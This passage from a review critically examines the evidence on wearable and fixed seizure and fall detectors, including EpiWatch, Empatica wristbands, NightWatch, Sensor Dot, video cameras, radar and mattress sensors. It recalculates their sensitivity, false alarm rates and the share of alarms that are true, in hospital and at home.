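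Their tables also contain mistakes. They list 856 people with seizures for a study of 75 people. They show another study catching 20 of 20 focal seizures but give its sensitivity as 75%, and it isn't clear which figure went into the average. They split the trial by Onorati and colleagues into children and adults, and the two parts add up to 61 of 66 seizures caught, when the correct number is 65. The lower figure seems to come from multiplying the number of seizures by sensitivities that Onorati and colleagues had reduced to allow for repeated seizures in the same patient. For the muscle-sensor trial, the tables give the better result, 29 of 29. Errors like these partly cancel out across 31 studies, so "about nine in ten" is probably a fair summary of tonic-clonic detection in hospital.

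### Focal seizures

Focal seizures take many forms, as Swinnen and colleagues point out, whereas tonic-clonic seizures have a typical pattern of movement that makes them easier to detect. Mohamed and colleagues pooled nine studies of focal seizures, with 660 patients, and found a sensitivity of 73.5% (interval 57% to 87%) and 2.85 false alarms per 24 hours.

That average combines two different groups of studies. The three that looked only at focal seizures reported sensitivities of 66% to 75%, with 13 to 51 false alarms a day. The other six all used heart-rate sensors and reported 0.25 to 1.2 false alarms a day. But four of those six came from a Danish team that had selected patients whose heart rate rises sharply during a seizure, and the detector in one of the other two caught 31% of seizures. Selection also raised sensitivity in a study of a sensor shirt, from 66% to 81%, when the researchers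 left out patients whose seizures barely affected the heart.

In the Danish team's 2025 trial of an ECG patch, the detection rate depended heavily on which patients were eligible. In the 17 patients whose heart rate rose enough during a seizure, the detector caught 38 of 42 seizures (90.5%), including all 19 tonic-clonic seizures and 19 of 23 focal ones. In the other 19 patients, it caught 12 of 73, all focal. Across all 36 patients, it caught 50 of 115 seizures (43%), including about a third of the focal ones. The trial excluded seizures shorter than 20 seconds and those visible only on the EEG.

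The 90.5% figure is still useful to people who know they are in the eligible half. The researchers suggest that an ordinary smartwatch could check eligibility at home by recording heart rate during a seizure. Everyone who had a tonic-clonic seizure in the trial was eligible, so the restriction matters mainly for people with focal seizures. Even among eligible patients, the detector gave an average of 2.5 false alarms a day, with a median of 1.1. Four patients accounted for 65 of the 90 false alarms.

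### The EpiWatch trial

EpiWatch runs on an Apple Watch and was developed at a company spun out of Johns Hopkins Medicine. The American Hospital Association reported in *The FDA Clears Apple Watch-Powered Platform for Seizure Monitoring* (2025) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. Krauss, Shah and colleagues first presented the main trial in *High Accuracy for Detecting Tonic Clonic Seizures (TCSs) Using an Apple Watch* (2024), and the full paper followed in May 2026.

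The researchers enrolled 242 people aged five and over at four children's and two adult monitoring units. Neither the participants nor the independent panel that classified every event saw the app's detections. Thirty-seven participants had a total of 47 tonic-clonic seizures, and the app detected 46 of them (98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 99.9%). Krauss and colleagues also give a lower estimate, 94%, after adjusting for age group. Half of the detections came within 31.5 seconds, according to HealthDay, and the app detected every tonic-clonic seizure during sleep.

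The one miss happened because a caregiver was holding down the arm on which an adolescent wore the watch. The missing alert did no harm because the caregiver was already there. But the miss suggests the app depends heavily on arm movement, and a sleeper's arm can also be trapped under the body when nobody else is in the room.

The app gave 56 false alarms in 16,189 hours, or 0.08 per 24 hours. Twenty were other seizures with visible movement, which many families would want to know about. The American Academy of Neurology reports that another 35 occurred during activities such as playing video games or other repetitive movements. Excluding the 20 seizures, the app gave a false alarm about every 19 days.

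The Academy also reports that 87% of participants had no false alarms, but they wore the watch for only 67 hours on average. Even if everyone had been equally prone to false alarms, about 79% would have had none in that time. At the average rate, someone who wore the watch for a month would get two or three. Some participants had many more false alarms than others. About ten had two or more, and together they accounted for roughly 34 of the 56.

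According to the Academy, the researchers said the app's false alarm rate was 90% lower than that of other devices, which gave 0.67 to 2.52 false alarms a day. Those two figures match two trials of muscle sensors that Onorati and colleagues describe, and the higher one includes the badly placed sensors. Other detectors come much closer to the app's rate. Ten of the 31 studies in the meta-analysis reported fewer than 0.33 false alarms a day, although most of those studies were smaller. One competitor is EpiSave, an app for cheap Android watches that its developers want to make free in poorer countries. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* describes EpiSave's trial, with 384 patients in eight European units. Mohamed and colleagues list a study with the same number of patients, presumably this one, in which the detector caught 47 of 49 seizures and gave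 0.13 false alarms a day.

EpiWatch's developer funded the trial, and several of the researchers disclosed ties to the company. The independent panel limits how much this could have influenced the counts, but not how much it could have influenced the choice of rival devices. The comparison with those devices is the weakest part of the case for the app.

### The US standard for clearance

The FDA clears a seizure detector only if it performs well enough in a trial like these. The wristband that Onorati and colleagues tested had to give fewer than two false alarms a day, and the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity had to be above 0.7. It had to meet both requirements separately in children and adults.

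The wristband met the targets. After correction for repeated seizures in the same patient, its sensitivity was 92% in people aged 6 to 20 (lower confidence limit 85%) and 94% in adults (lower confidence limit 89%). The younger group had 1.26 false alarms a day and the adults 0.57. Nearly half of each group had no false alarms, but 15% of all patients had more than two a day.

Because the sensitivity requirement applies to the lower limit, a detector in a small trial has to catch almost every seizure. One that caught 10 out of 10 would narrowly fail, with a lower limit of 69%, while one that caught 11 out of 11 would pass. Onorati and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 17 patients with seizures in each age group.

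The false alarm requirement is much easier to meet. A device that gave 1.9 false alarms a day would pass, although that adds up to almost 700 a year. For someone with one seizure a month, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be for real seizures. Onorati and colleagues suggest that the FDA sets no requirement for positive predictive value because it depends so much on how often a person has seizures. Clearance therefore shows that a device detects most of its target seizures, but not whether a particular family could live with its false alarms.

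A buyer also needs to check which uses the clearance covers. Lamrani, Jahani and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Commercially Available Seizure Detection Wearables in Canada* that the FDA cleared Embrace2, Empatica's later wristband, for detecting tonic-clonic seizures during rest. Empatica's *Indications For Use and Safety Information* states that the device is not intended for use during physical activity and that its effectiveness for other kinds of seizure has not been established.

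The wristband in the trial gave no false alarms at rest, which made up about 38% of the 429 days of recording, or roughly 3,900 hours. By the rule of dividing three by the monitored time, the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm in about 160 eight-hour nights. In daily life, the rate appears to be about one in 50 such nights, based on Chen and colleagues' figures, which is worse than that upper limit.

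### A live test in Canada

Jahani and colleagues tested the Embrace2 wristband with its alerts switched on in a Canadian monitoring unit in 2024 and 2025 (*Epilepsia*, January 2026; summarized in the news article *Mixed Results for Wearable Device’s Seizure Detection*). Seventy-two patients, with an average age of 39, wore the wristband for a total of 373 days. It detected all 16 tonic-clonic seizures that happened while it was on the wrist and working, but none of the 510 focal seizures.

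Empatica doesn't market the wristband for focal seizures, so the second result is not surprising. But a doctor using it to count these patients' seizures would have counted 16 out of 526, or 3%. The doctor therefore couldn't tell from a month with no recorded seizures whether a patient's focal seizures had stopped.

There were 29 false alarms, mostly during rhythmic movements such as brushing teeth. The rate of 0.08 a day equals EpiWatch's and is a tenth of what Onorati and colleagues measured. Part of the difference is because the Canadian patients used the stricter "Active" mode, which gave 0.27 false alarms a day in the earlier trial. Age may explain some of the rest, since more than half of the patients in that trial were 20 or younger.

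Testing with live alerts also revealed failures that a test on stored recordings can't show. One of the 16 alerts never arrived because the Wi-Fi connection had dropped. Seven alerts arrived overnight, when the EEG technicians were off duty, and nurses responded to only three of them. Staff may not always have been carrying the phones that received the alerts.

The table compares the four trials. The last column is the positive predictive value, calculated from the published counts or rates.

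| Device | Target seizures caught | 95% confidence interval | False alarms per 24 hours | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiWatch | 46 of 47 | 89% to 99.9% | 0.08 | 45% |
| Empatica wristbands, sensitive setting | 65 of 66 | 92% to 100% | 0.84 | 15% |
| Embrace2, stricter setting | 16 of 16 | 79% to 100% | 0.08 | 36% |
| ECG patch, eligible patients only | 38 of 42 | 77% to 97% | 2.5 | 30% |

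The intervals for sensitivity overlap, so these trials can't show which device catches the most seizures. The false alarm rates differ by much more than chance would explain, but the trials also differed in their patients, their settings and how freely patients could move about, which could account for the difference.

### How a ward differs from a home

Most monitoring units keep patients in or near their beds, attached to EEG equipment. The Embrace developers acknowledge that this limits patients' range of activity, in a summary included in MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind Picard to present at the American Epilepsy Society* (2024). Patients on a ward seldom cook, cycle or carry shopping, so the device has fewer chances to give a false alarm. Onorati and colleagues think longer recordings, with more time spent up and about, partly explain why their wristband gave 0.84 false alarms a day when an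 earlier trial with the same sensors had found 0.2.

Some wards allow more movement. One of the two Danish units in the ECG trial had an exercise room, a playground and a patio, and patients wore wireless equipment. The ECG detector's rate of 2.5 false alarms a day may therefore be closer to its rate at home than a lower rate from a stricter ward would be.

Doctors often reduce a patient's medication during the stay so that seizures happen while the cameras are running. More frequent seizures raise the share of alarms that are true. Participants in the EpiWatch trial had tonic-clonic seizures at a rate of about 25 per person per year, and 45% of the app's alarms were true, compared with an expected 29% for someone with one seizure a month. Seizures may also be stronger on less medication, and therefore easier to detect than those a person has at home.

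Hospital stays are also short. Patients in the meta-analysis were observed for an average of 53 hours, which is too little time to find out whether someone will still be wearing the device after six months. Problems can appear even sooner, and half of the patients who gave up the ECG patch early did so within a day and a half.

It is also unclear how well wearables work in each stage of sleep. The American Epilepsy Society's *Position Statement on Noninvasive Seizure Detection/Alerting Devices* (2026) explains that the skin's sweat response is weaker in deep sleep, and that muscles go slack during dreaming sleep, which changes the signals a detector relies on. A trial with 47 seizures, only some of them at night, is too small to test each stage separately.

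Finally, ward staff put the device on, charge it and restart it when it fails. Even with their help, the ECG system lost its signal for 4.5% of the monitoring time, mainly because staff did not follow up eight technical warnings as the protocol required. This led to three gaps of more than 15 hours each. The system's reported sensitivity excludes the lost time, and the Canadian figure of 16 out of 16 likewise covers only the time when the wristband was working.

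## Testing seizure detectors at home

Homes lack a hospital ward's staff and continuous video-EEG, so researchers cannot identify seizures there as reliably. In the home studies, detectors still caught most of the known tonic-clonic seizures. But seizures that both the device and the family missed usually left no record, so the published sensitivities are probably too high. Detectors were much worse at catching focal seizures at home than in hospital.

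### NightWatch in residential care

Two Dutch trials used a video camera pointed at the bed to test NightWatch, the night-time armband that measures movement and heart rate. *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in a residential care setting* (Arends, Thijs and colleagues, 2018) studied adults with an intellectual disability who lived at epilepsy centres and had more than one major seizure a month at night. Twenty-eight people completed the trial, which covered 1,826 nights and 809 major seizures. The median sensitivity per person was 86%, and the median positive predictive value was 49%.

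These medians give someone with two seizures as much weight as someone with a hundred, and they don't show the worst cases. Performance looks worse in the totals, where 1,402 of 2,040 alarms were false and only 31% were true. If each of the 638 true alarms matched a different seizure, the armband caught about 79% of the seizures. Three people accounted for 75% of the false alarms, with 6.3, 3.6 and 3.2 a night. They raised the average to 0.77 false alarms per night, about three times the median of 0.25. A night nurse who looks after everyone on a corridor has to answer every alarm, and one resident like these three can account for most of them.

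Some residents got little from the device. Two of them had three major seizures, and the armband caught none of these.

Without EEG, trial nurses had to decide from the video whether an event was a seizure and, if so, whether it was a major one. To test how reliable such judgments are, Arends and colleagues showed 50 events to eight observers and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.77 for telling major seizures from everything else and 0.61 for naming the exact type. The nurses found 55 of the 809 major seizures hard to classify. Minor seizures accounted for 368 of the false alarms, so the line between major and minor affected the results considerably.

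The matching rule was also generous, counting an alarm as true if it came between three minutes before and five minutes after the start of a major seizure. For the person with 6.3 false alarms per eight-hour night, about one in ten eight-minute windows would contain an unrelated alarm.

### NightWatch in children's homes

van Westrhenen, Lazeron and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy*, tested a version of the armband with an algorithm adjusted for children. Fifty-three children aged 4 to 16 used it at home for two months. The researchers had usable video of 51 of them, covering 2,310 nights and 552 major seizures. The armband caught 492 of the seizures (89%). The median sensitivity per child was 100%, but the range was 46% to 100%.

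Only 32 of the children had a major seizure during the trial. The armband caught every seizure in 19 of them, but ten of those 19 had four seizures or fewer, including three who had just one. A perfect score is much easier to get with one seizure than with fifty. The overall detection rate of 89% depends heavily on three boys, who had 303 of the 552 seizures. One of them had 147, and the armband missed about 29 of these, nearly half of all known misses.

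Sensitivity also depended on the type of seizure.

| Seizure type | Seizures caught | Sensitivity over all seizures | Median sensitivity per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic-clonic | 191 of 204 | 94% | 100% |
| Tonic, longer than 30 seconds | 16 of 30 | 53% | 100% |
| Hyperkinetic (violent movement) | 40 of 48 | 83% | 75% |
| Other major seizures | 245 of 270 | 91% | 100% |

The armband detected only 53% of the long tonic seizures, although the median detection rate per child was 100%. This can happen when several children have one or two seizures that the device catches, and a few have many that it misses. The 53% figure is more useful to parents of a child who has long tonic seizures.

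The median false alarm rate was 0.04 an hour, or roughly one every two nights, as the average recording lasted about 12 hours. The highest rate was 0.53 an hour, or more than six a night, in a 16-year-old girl who had no major seizures in 18 nights. Children with learning disabilities had a higher median rate than the others (0.05 against 0.02 an hour). Of the 1,642 false alarms, 29% were for seizures that the researchers did not class as major.

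The share of alarms that were true ranged from 3% to 94% across children, with a median of 24%. That median excludes the 19 children who had no major seizures, nearly all of whom had false alarms. Counting these children as 0% would lower the median to about 12%.

Every child who joined the trial had a history of at least one major seizure a week, yet 19 had none during it. Families may be most likely to sign up when seizures are at their worst, and doctors increased the medication of 15 children during the trial. Parents who buy a detector after a bad month may also see fewer seizures afterwards, and so find that fewer of its alarms are true than they expected.

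The researchers excluded 27 nights because of a poor pulse signal. On each of those nights the armband gave a technical alarm, a separate sound used to alert caregivers to reposition the sensor, and nobody responded. The sensitivity figures therefore leave out some nights when the device was not working properly.

Public bodies and charities paid for most of the work. According to the funding statement for *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy*, the manufacturer, LivAssured, had no role in the design or analysis but holds an exclusive licence to use the data commercially.

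### Misses that nobody saw

A camera filmed every night of the children's trial, but trial nurses watched only 5% of the recordings in full. For the rest, they checked only the moments when the armband sounded, when a caregiver had noted a seizure, or when a separate computer program had found a possible seizure in the video. The program was a weak safeguard because it found only 30% of the major seizures in the median child. It looks for movements at particular frequencies, and the stored video's unstable frame rate distorted them.

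These methods found 60 misses. The program found 40, the nurses' full viewing found 13 and caregivers found 10, with three found by both the program and caregivers.

van Westrhenen and colleagues argue that few seizures escaped them. The 5% of recordings that nurses watched in full contained 25 seizures, which suggests about 500 in the whole trial, and the researchers had counted 552. But the same sample is much less reassuring about the armband. The 13 misses that only the nurses found must have been in the recordings they watched. The armband therefore caught at most 12 of those 25 seizures.

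The table shows how the estimated sensitivity changes with different assumptions about the unseen misses.

| Assumption | Estimated misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 known misses are the only ones | 60 | 89% |
| The video program found 30% of all misses (40 ÷ 0.30) | 133 | 79% |
| The nurses' 5% sample was typical (13 ÷ 0.05, plus the 47 found in other ways) | 307 | 62% |

The last estimate is very rough, because it is based on only 25 seizures, and many of them could have come from one child on one bad night. Still, unseen misses can only lower the figure, so the true sensitivity is probably below 89%. The evidence is somewhat better for the adults in residential care, where nurses watched 10% of the nights in full. Arends and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the miss rate on those nights and the rate they had calculated from reported events.

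### A wristband in daily life

EpiMonitor is Empatica's current wristband system for detecting tonic-clonic seizures. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, 35 people aged 9 to 78 wore it in daily life for a total of 2,491 days. It caught 103 of 107 seizures (96%, or 94% after correction for repeated seizures in the same person). At 0.24 false alarms a day, it gave about 598 false alarms (0.24 × 2,491). The share of alarms that were true was therefore about 15%:

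103 ÷ (103 + 598) = 0.147

Empatica funded the study, all four authors list the company as their affiliation, and the results come from a conference abstract. Everyone in the analysis had at least one seizure while wearing the band. Including people who had none would have added false alarms but no true ones, lowering the share of true alarms below 15%.

The study used no camera. When the wristband sent an alert, caregivers could confirm the seizure or mark the alert as false, and they could log a missed seizure by hand. Two raters then independently examined the wristband's signals for every alert and every logged seizure. This checks the alerts fairly well, but the raters did not examine the rest of the recording, so a seizure that set off no alert and that nobody noticed could not be among the 107. Chen and colleagues call their result "positive percentage agreement", the term statisticians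 use instead of sensitivity when the reference standard is imperfect.

A formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a device really catches a share *S* of seizures, and people notice a share *q* of the ones it misses. If researchers confirm every true alarm, the study will report:

Apparent sensitivity = *S* / (*S* + (1 − *S*) × *q*)

A device that catches 80% of seizures will appear to catch 89% if people notice half of its misses. If they notice none, any device that catches at least one seizure will appear to catch 100%.

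### How much do diaries leave out?

Nobody measured *q* in the EpiMonitor study, but other research shows how often people fail to report seizures. Pedro Viana and colleagues implanted a small EEG electrode under the skin of ten adults with treatment-resistant epilepsy, as HealthDay (2025) reported. The participants recorded their EEG for a median of 438 days and kept an electronic diary. The EEG showed 754 seizures, and 52% of them were missing from the diaries.

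The diaries also contained 140 reports with no identifiable seizure on the EEG. Most of these (68%) described seizures in which the person stayed aware. Some may have been ordinary sensations, but a small electrode can also miss a seizure in a distant part of the brain. Agreement between diary and EEG ranged from almost none in one participant (F-measure 0.06) to nearly complete in another (0.97).

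The 52% doesn't apply directly to EpiMonitor, because tonic-clonic seizures are much harder to overlook than most focal ones, and a caregiver may notice a seizure that the patient can't remember. But people miss tonic-clonic seizures too. Ewan Nurse and colleagues (2026) studied people who had them during video-EEG outside hospital. Nearly half left at least one of these seizures unreported, and 15.4% reported none. This was a selected group, and the figures are percentages of patients, not of seizures.

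The four known misses in the EpiMonitor study would imply the following sensitivities, depending on how many misses people noticed.

| Share of misses that people noticed | Estimated misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 96% |
| Half | 8 | 93% |
| A quarter | 16 | 87% |
| 14% | 28 | 79% |
| One in ten | 40 | 72% |

The 14% row matches the study cited by Mohamed and colleagues in which patients failed to report 85.8% of their seizures during sleep. That comparison is pessimistic because the study included all kinds of seizure. But the seizures a wristband misses are probably weaker than average, so they are less likely to wake anyone. With only four known misses, chance could also shift these estimates considerably. A sensitivity between 85% and 95% seems plausible, but the wristband study can't rule out a lower one.

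An incomplete diary can also make correct alarms look false. The two raters reduced this problem in the EpiMonitor study by checking the signals behind alerts that caregivers hadn't confirmed.

### The source of another 15%

The 2026 roadmap *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* also puts the share of true alerts at about 15% for devices like Embrace2, the wristband that EpiMonitor replaced. It cites a 2020 paper by Arnal and colleagues, which doesn't support the claim because it compares a sleep-recording headband with standard sleep-laboratory equipment.

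This may be a numbering mistake, because the roadmap cites the same paper for the headband a few pages earlier. The real source could be the hospital trial by Onorati and colleagues, which is also in the roadmap's reference list. In that trial, 15% of the wristband's alarms were true at the more sensitive setting. However, the roadmap cites the trial only for the wristband's sensitivity.

The hospital trial and the EpiMonitor study both found a predictive value of 15%, partly by coincidence. The hospital patients had about 0.15 seizures and 0.84 false alarms a day, while the people at home had about 0.04 seizures and 0.24 false alarms. Both groups had between five and six false alarms for every seizure. Like any predictive value, the 15% applies only to people with a similar ratio of false alarms to seizures.

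### Focal seizures and EEG behind the ear

Sensor Dot, a small recorder connected to electrodes behind the ears, shows the clearest drop in detection between hospital and home. Macea, Bhagubai and colleagues tested it on focal seizures that impair awareness (*In-hospital and home-based long-term monitoring of focal epilepsy*, 2023). The device stored the EEG for later analysis and did not send alarms. In hospital, the detection algorithm found 11 of 21 seizures (52%). At home, it found 23 of the 101 seizures that patients reported (23%).

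| | In hospital | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 16 |
| Hours analysed | 1,379 | 11,592 |
| Reference standard | Video-EEG | Patient's diary |
| Seizures found | 11 of 21 | 23 of 101 |
| Temporal-lobe seizures found | 7 of 10 | 19 of 68 |
| False detections per hour | 7.1 | 7.8 |

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 101 seizures at home were only those that patients reported, and some reports may have been wrong. Patients in the hospital group reported just 15 of their 21 seizures. The algorithm also found 19 unreported seizures during sleep at home, which aren't included in the 23%. Adding them would give 42 of 120, or 35%, but that would be too favourable because it would still leave out any unreported seizures the algorithm missed.

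Even so, much of the drop is probably real. Patients or their families had to attach the electrodes themselves and sometimes put them in the wrong place. Movement also disturbed the signal. The developers had trained the algorithm on hospital recordings made with a different type of electrode, which gives a cleaner signal than the dry patches patients wore at home.

The 23% figure also excludes most of the time patients spent at home. Macea and colleagues discarded 64% of the home recordings because of poor signal quality. Patients didn't wear the device at all on 531 of 1,891 possible days, often because of skin irritation or itching, but also because of holidays, sport or social events. The usable recordings added up to 483 full days, about a quarter of the study period. If seizures were equally common during the rest of the period, the algorithm found only about 6% of the seizures patients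 would have reported (0.255 × 0.23).

A live alarm based on this algorithm would be unusable because the algorithm made nearly 8 false detections an hour, or 186 a day. Only about one in 3,900 of its detections matched a reported seizure.

One remedy is to have a person check what the algorithm finds. Swinnen, Bhagubai and colleagues (2026), in *A multicenter, video-EEG-based validation of a multimodal wearable device*, tried this with Sensor Dot in 192 adults at several European hospitals. Their algorithm used heart signals as well as EEG and found 447 of 616 focal seizures (73%), but only 0.4% of its detections were real seizures. An expert then reviewed each detection without seeing the video-EEG. Of the detections the expert kept, 83% were real, but the expert had rejected 254 of the 447 seizures the algorithm had found, so sensitivity fell to 31%.

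The review took about eight minutes for each day of recording. It left roughly 40 false detections in 11,443 hours, or one every 12 days, which would be low enough for counting seizures. But a review done afterwards can't bring help during a seizure. In a subset of the same patients, diaries caught 47% of seizures, more than the reviewed recordings did, although only 60% of the diary entries were correct. Swinnen and colleagues suggest using both, because each may catch seizures the other misses.

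The method worked much better for some patients than for others. After review, sensitivity was 47% for seizures from the temporal lobe, which is close to the electrodes, and 6% for those from the frontal lobe. It was 74% for seizures with a clear EEG pattern and a racing heart, but the researchers identified that group using the full video-EEG. It has not yet been shown that doctors could pick out suitable patients beforehand. These results all come from hospitals, and Swinnen and colleagues expect more disturbed signals at home, citing the earlier drop from 52% to 23%.

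### Does tonic-clonic detection hold up at home?

Detection of tonic-clonic seizures seems to decline much less at home. Empatica's wristbands caught 65 of 66 in hospital and 103 of 107 in daily life. NightWatch caught 94% of the seizures researchers identified in children at home, and a median of 96% per person in adults in residential care. All the home figures are uncertain because some missed seizures may have gone unnoticed, but even if people noticed only a quarter of the seizures that Empatica's EpiMonitor missed, it still caught about 87%.

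False alarms didn't clearly increase at home either. EpiMonitor gave 0.24 false alarms a day, close to the 0.27 that Onorati and colleagues measured in hospital at the stricter setting and well below the 0.84 at the sensitive one. This is surprising, because people do much more at home. But Chen and colleagues don't give the setting their participants used, and the wristband was new, so the comparison can't show that daily life has no effect. NightWatch mostly avoids the effects of daily activity because people wear it only in bed, where they move roughly as little as they would on a ward.

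Lamrani and colleagues were more cautious in their review of the three detectors on sale in Canada. They concluded that the devices had not been tested enough outside hospital for doctors to recommend them strongly for daily life. Seven of the eight studies they reviewed took place in epilepsy monitoring units. They also advised doctors to tell patients that the devices had not yet been shown to count seizures better than patients' own recall. The review did not assess NightWatch's performance, because the armband was not among the three products, and it was published before the EpiMonitor results. The NightWatch and EpiMonitor results strengthen the case for detectors for tonic-clonic seizures, but one of the two sources is a short abstract from a manufacturer. The main trial of EpiWatch, the app with the best hospital results, provides no evidence from homes because, as the American Academy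 of Neurology notes, every seizure happened in a monitoring unit.

A later official appraisal, Health Technology Wales' *Wearable and bed-based technologies to detect tonic-clonic seizures in people with epilepsy* (2026), found enough evidence to start writing guidance but called the devices' real-world accuracy uncertain. It estimated that about half of the alarms from multi-sensor armbands and wristbands are true. That is close to the median for adults using NightWatch in residential care, about twice the share of all alarms that were true in the children's trial (23%), and more than three times the figure for EpiMonitor.

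## Cameras, radar and bed sensors

Wearable detectors work only while someone is wearing them, and in Chaudhuri's trial people were not wearing theirs during eight of the 12 falls. Cameras, radar units and mattress sensors stay in place and usually run on mains power. They suit people who forget to wear a pendant or pull off a wristband, such as some people with dementia, some children and some adults with an intellectual disability.

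A fixed sensor covers only one room or one bed. If a bedroom camera catches 90% of the falls in its view, but half of a woman's falls happen elsewhere in her flat, it catches only 45% of her falls. Published tests rarely report enough to calculate this. Broadley and colleagues reviewed ten studies that used fixed sensors on real falls, and none reported how much time participants spent within range.

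### How video becomes an alarm

*Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data* (Debard, Mertens and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical video fall detector, which first has to find the person. Because the camera doesn't move, the software can keep a continually updated image of the background and subtract it from each new frame. The largest shape left over should be the person.

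Next, the software calculates the ratio of the shape's width to its height, how fast that ratio is changing, the shape's angle, and the speeds of its centre and head. Many newer systems instead use a neural network to locate the person's joints.

The third step is to classify a sequence of these measurements. For each second of video, the software takes the average and the highest value of each measurement, adds the values from neighbouring seconds, and passes them to a support vector machine, which labels that second as a fall or not. The software ignores a second labelled as a fall if no neighbouring second has the same label.

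Some services add a human reviewer. The detector saves a short clip of each suspected fall, and the reviewer either dismisses it or sends someone to the room. The detector can then use a lower threshold, because a false alarm takes the reviewer a few seconds instead of waking a relative. But the reviewer can't catch a fall that the detector missed, and may dismiss a real one. The expert who checked Sensor Dot's detections rejected more than half of the real seizures. A video-language model, which answers questions about a clip, could replace the human reviewer. A test of such a model should count the real falls it rejects as misses.

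### Cameras and real falls

Between 2009 and 2013, Debard and colleagues put cameras in the homes of seven people aged 74 to 95, including a nursing-home room and four assisted-living rooms. They recorded more than 21,000 hours of video and 29 falls, 25 of them by two women.

The researchers tested their detector on 21 of the falls, along with the 24 hours of video before each one. They chose the camera with the best view of each fall. They left out four falls that happened partly out of view, three that happened with someone else in the room, and one whose recording was lost.

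The same method had detected 22 of 25 acted falls in a public dataset, about as many as earlier systems. It did far worse on the real falls at every setting.

| Setting | Real falls caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| The setting that worked best on acted falls | 4 of 21 | 6 |
| More weight on catching falls | 5 of 21 | 11 |
| Still more | 8 of 21 | 65 |
| Most weight on catching falls | 13 of 21 | 179 |

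Human review would not make the last setting usable. At 30 seconds a clip, a reviewer would spend about an hour and a half a day on one resident's 179 clips, and eight of the 21 falls would still go undetected. If the detector had also missed the four falls that were partly out of view, it would have caught 13 of 25, or 52%.

Most problems began with locating the person. Older people often sit in one place for a long time, and the software gradually came to treat them as part of the background. When they got up, it detected two shapes, the person and a "ghost" in the chair. These ghosts contributed to five of the eight misses at the most sensitive setting. Objects such as furniture and walking aids also caused problems, partly or completely hiding the person after two-thirds of the 21 falls.

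Debard and colleagues looked at a random tenth of the false alarms to find their causes:

- another object of about the person's size (18%)
- a motionless person merging into the background (17%)
- a second person in the room (16%)
- the person's shape splitting in two (15%)
- the person coming close to the camera, walking under it or leaving its view (13%)
- ghosts (10%)
- changes in lighting (5%)
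- the person passing behind furniture (4%)
- moved furniture (2%)

The acted recordings contained few of these situations, so tests on them revealed little of the problem. In a follow-up paper, *Three ways to improve the performance of real-life camera-based fall detection systems*, Debard (2017) halved the number of false alarms with a better method of finding and following the person. Halving 179 false alarms a day would still leave about 90, which is far too many for an alarm system.

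These tests used stored video. Broadley and colleagues found no study up to March 2018 in which fixed sensors alone had sent live alarms for real falls. A few months later, *Automated Fall Detection Technology in Inpatient Geriatric Psychiatry* (Coahran, Hillier and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial of HELPER, a ceiling-mounted detector that sends alerts to a smartphone. On a geriatric mental health ward, HELPER detected four of five falls, and about 1% of its alarms were true, which implies roughly 400 alarms for the four falls. With only five falls, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 28% to over 99%.

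The hospital's records contained none of the four falls that HELPER detected, but they contained the one it missed. HELPER would have appeared to detect no falls if it had been evaluated against those records alone. A fixed detector may therefore help find falls that staff don't know about, even if its alarms are too unreliable for summoning immediate help.

### Depth cameras, radar and mattress sensors

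A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view, usually with infrared light, so it works in the dark and shadows affect it less. Its software can calculate how high a person is above the floor. A common method tracks that height over time, finds moments when the person is on or near the ground, and scores how likely it is that a fall came first. The score helps distinguish a fall from kneeling to look under the bed.

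Radar sends out radio waves and measures how movement changes the frequency of the reflections. The change is 2 × *v* × cos *θ* ÷ *λ*, where *v* is the person's speed, *θ* is the angle between the movement and the radar beam, and *λ* is the wavelength. For a 24 GHz unit, the wavelength is 1.25 centimetres. If someone directly under a ceiling unit falls at 2 metres per second, the frequency changes by 320 Hz. If the same fall is at an angle of 80 degrees to the beam of a wall unit, the change is only about 56 Hz, which is less than the 160 Hz produced by someone walking straight towards that unit at 1 metre per second. The radar's placement can therefore matter as much as its algorithm. Many newer units also estimate distance and direction, which gives the software some information about height.

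Mattress sensors respond to pressure. *Bed Sensor Technology for Objective Sleep Monitoring Within the Clinical Rehabilitation Setting* describes one made by Emfit, a strip 54 centimetres long and 1.4 millimetres thick that goes under the mattress, beneath the person's chest. Changes in pressure produce an electrical charge in its layers. Software can estimate heart rate, breathing and movement from this signal. If the pressure disappears, the software treats the person as having left the bed.

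The table lists common weaknesses of each type. Products differ, so an installer should test each item in the room itself.

| Sensor | Where it misses events | Typical causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | Bathrooms without a camera; behind furniture; outside the frame; in darkness, unless it has infrared lighting | A second person, pets, moved furniture, lights going on, someone dropping onto a sofa |
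| Depth camera | Bathrooms without a sensor; behind furniture; more than a few metres away | Someone kneeling or playing on the floor, a pet, a blanket sliding off the bed |
| Radar | Behind large metal objects; slow slides; falls across the beam | Pets, fans, a second person, movement behind a thin wall |
| Mattress sensor | Anywhere outside the bed; brief or irregular movements | Turning over, scratching, a pet or second person in the bed |

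Cameras and depth sensors have an advantage over most wearables in preventing long lies because they can tell by position whether a person is on the floor or in bed. A motion sensor worn on the waist gives similar readings in both places, so it has to recognise the fall itself. A camera can wait two minutes and sound an alarm only if the person is still on the floor, which would also catch a slow slide from a chair.

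*Testing non-wearable fall detection methods in the homes of older adults* (2016) compared Doppler radar, a pair of webcams and a depth camera in ten apartments over two years. The researchers then chose the depth camera for another 94 apartments, which is modest evidence in its favour because they had experienced the false alarms of all three. Rantz, Banerjee and colleagues (2014) installed depth cameras in six hospital rooms and collected a hundred weeks of recordings. No patient fell in view of the cameras, so stunt actors performed 50 falls. The recordings can show how often ordinary ward life sets off false alarms, but the detection results come only from acted falls. The engineers also developed a way to rewind a recording and look for what had led to a fall, which a wearable can't capture in the same detail.

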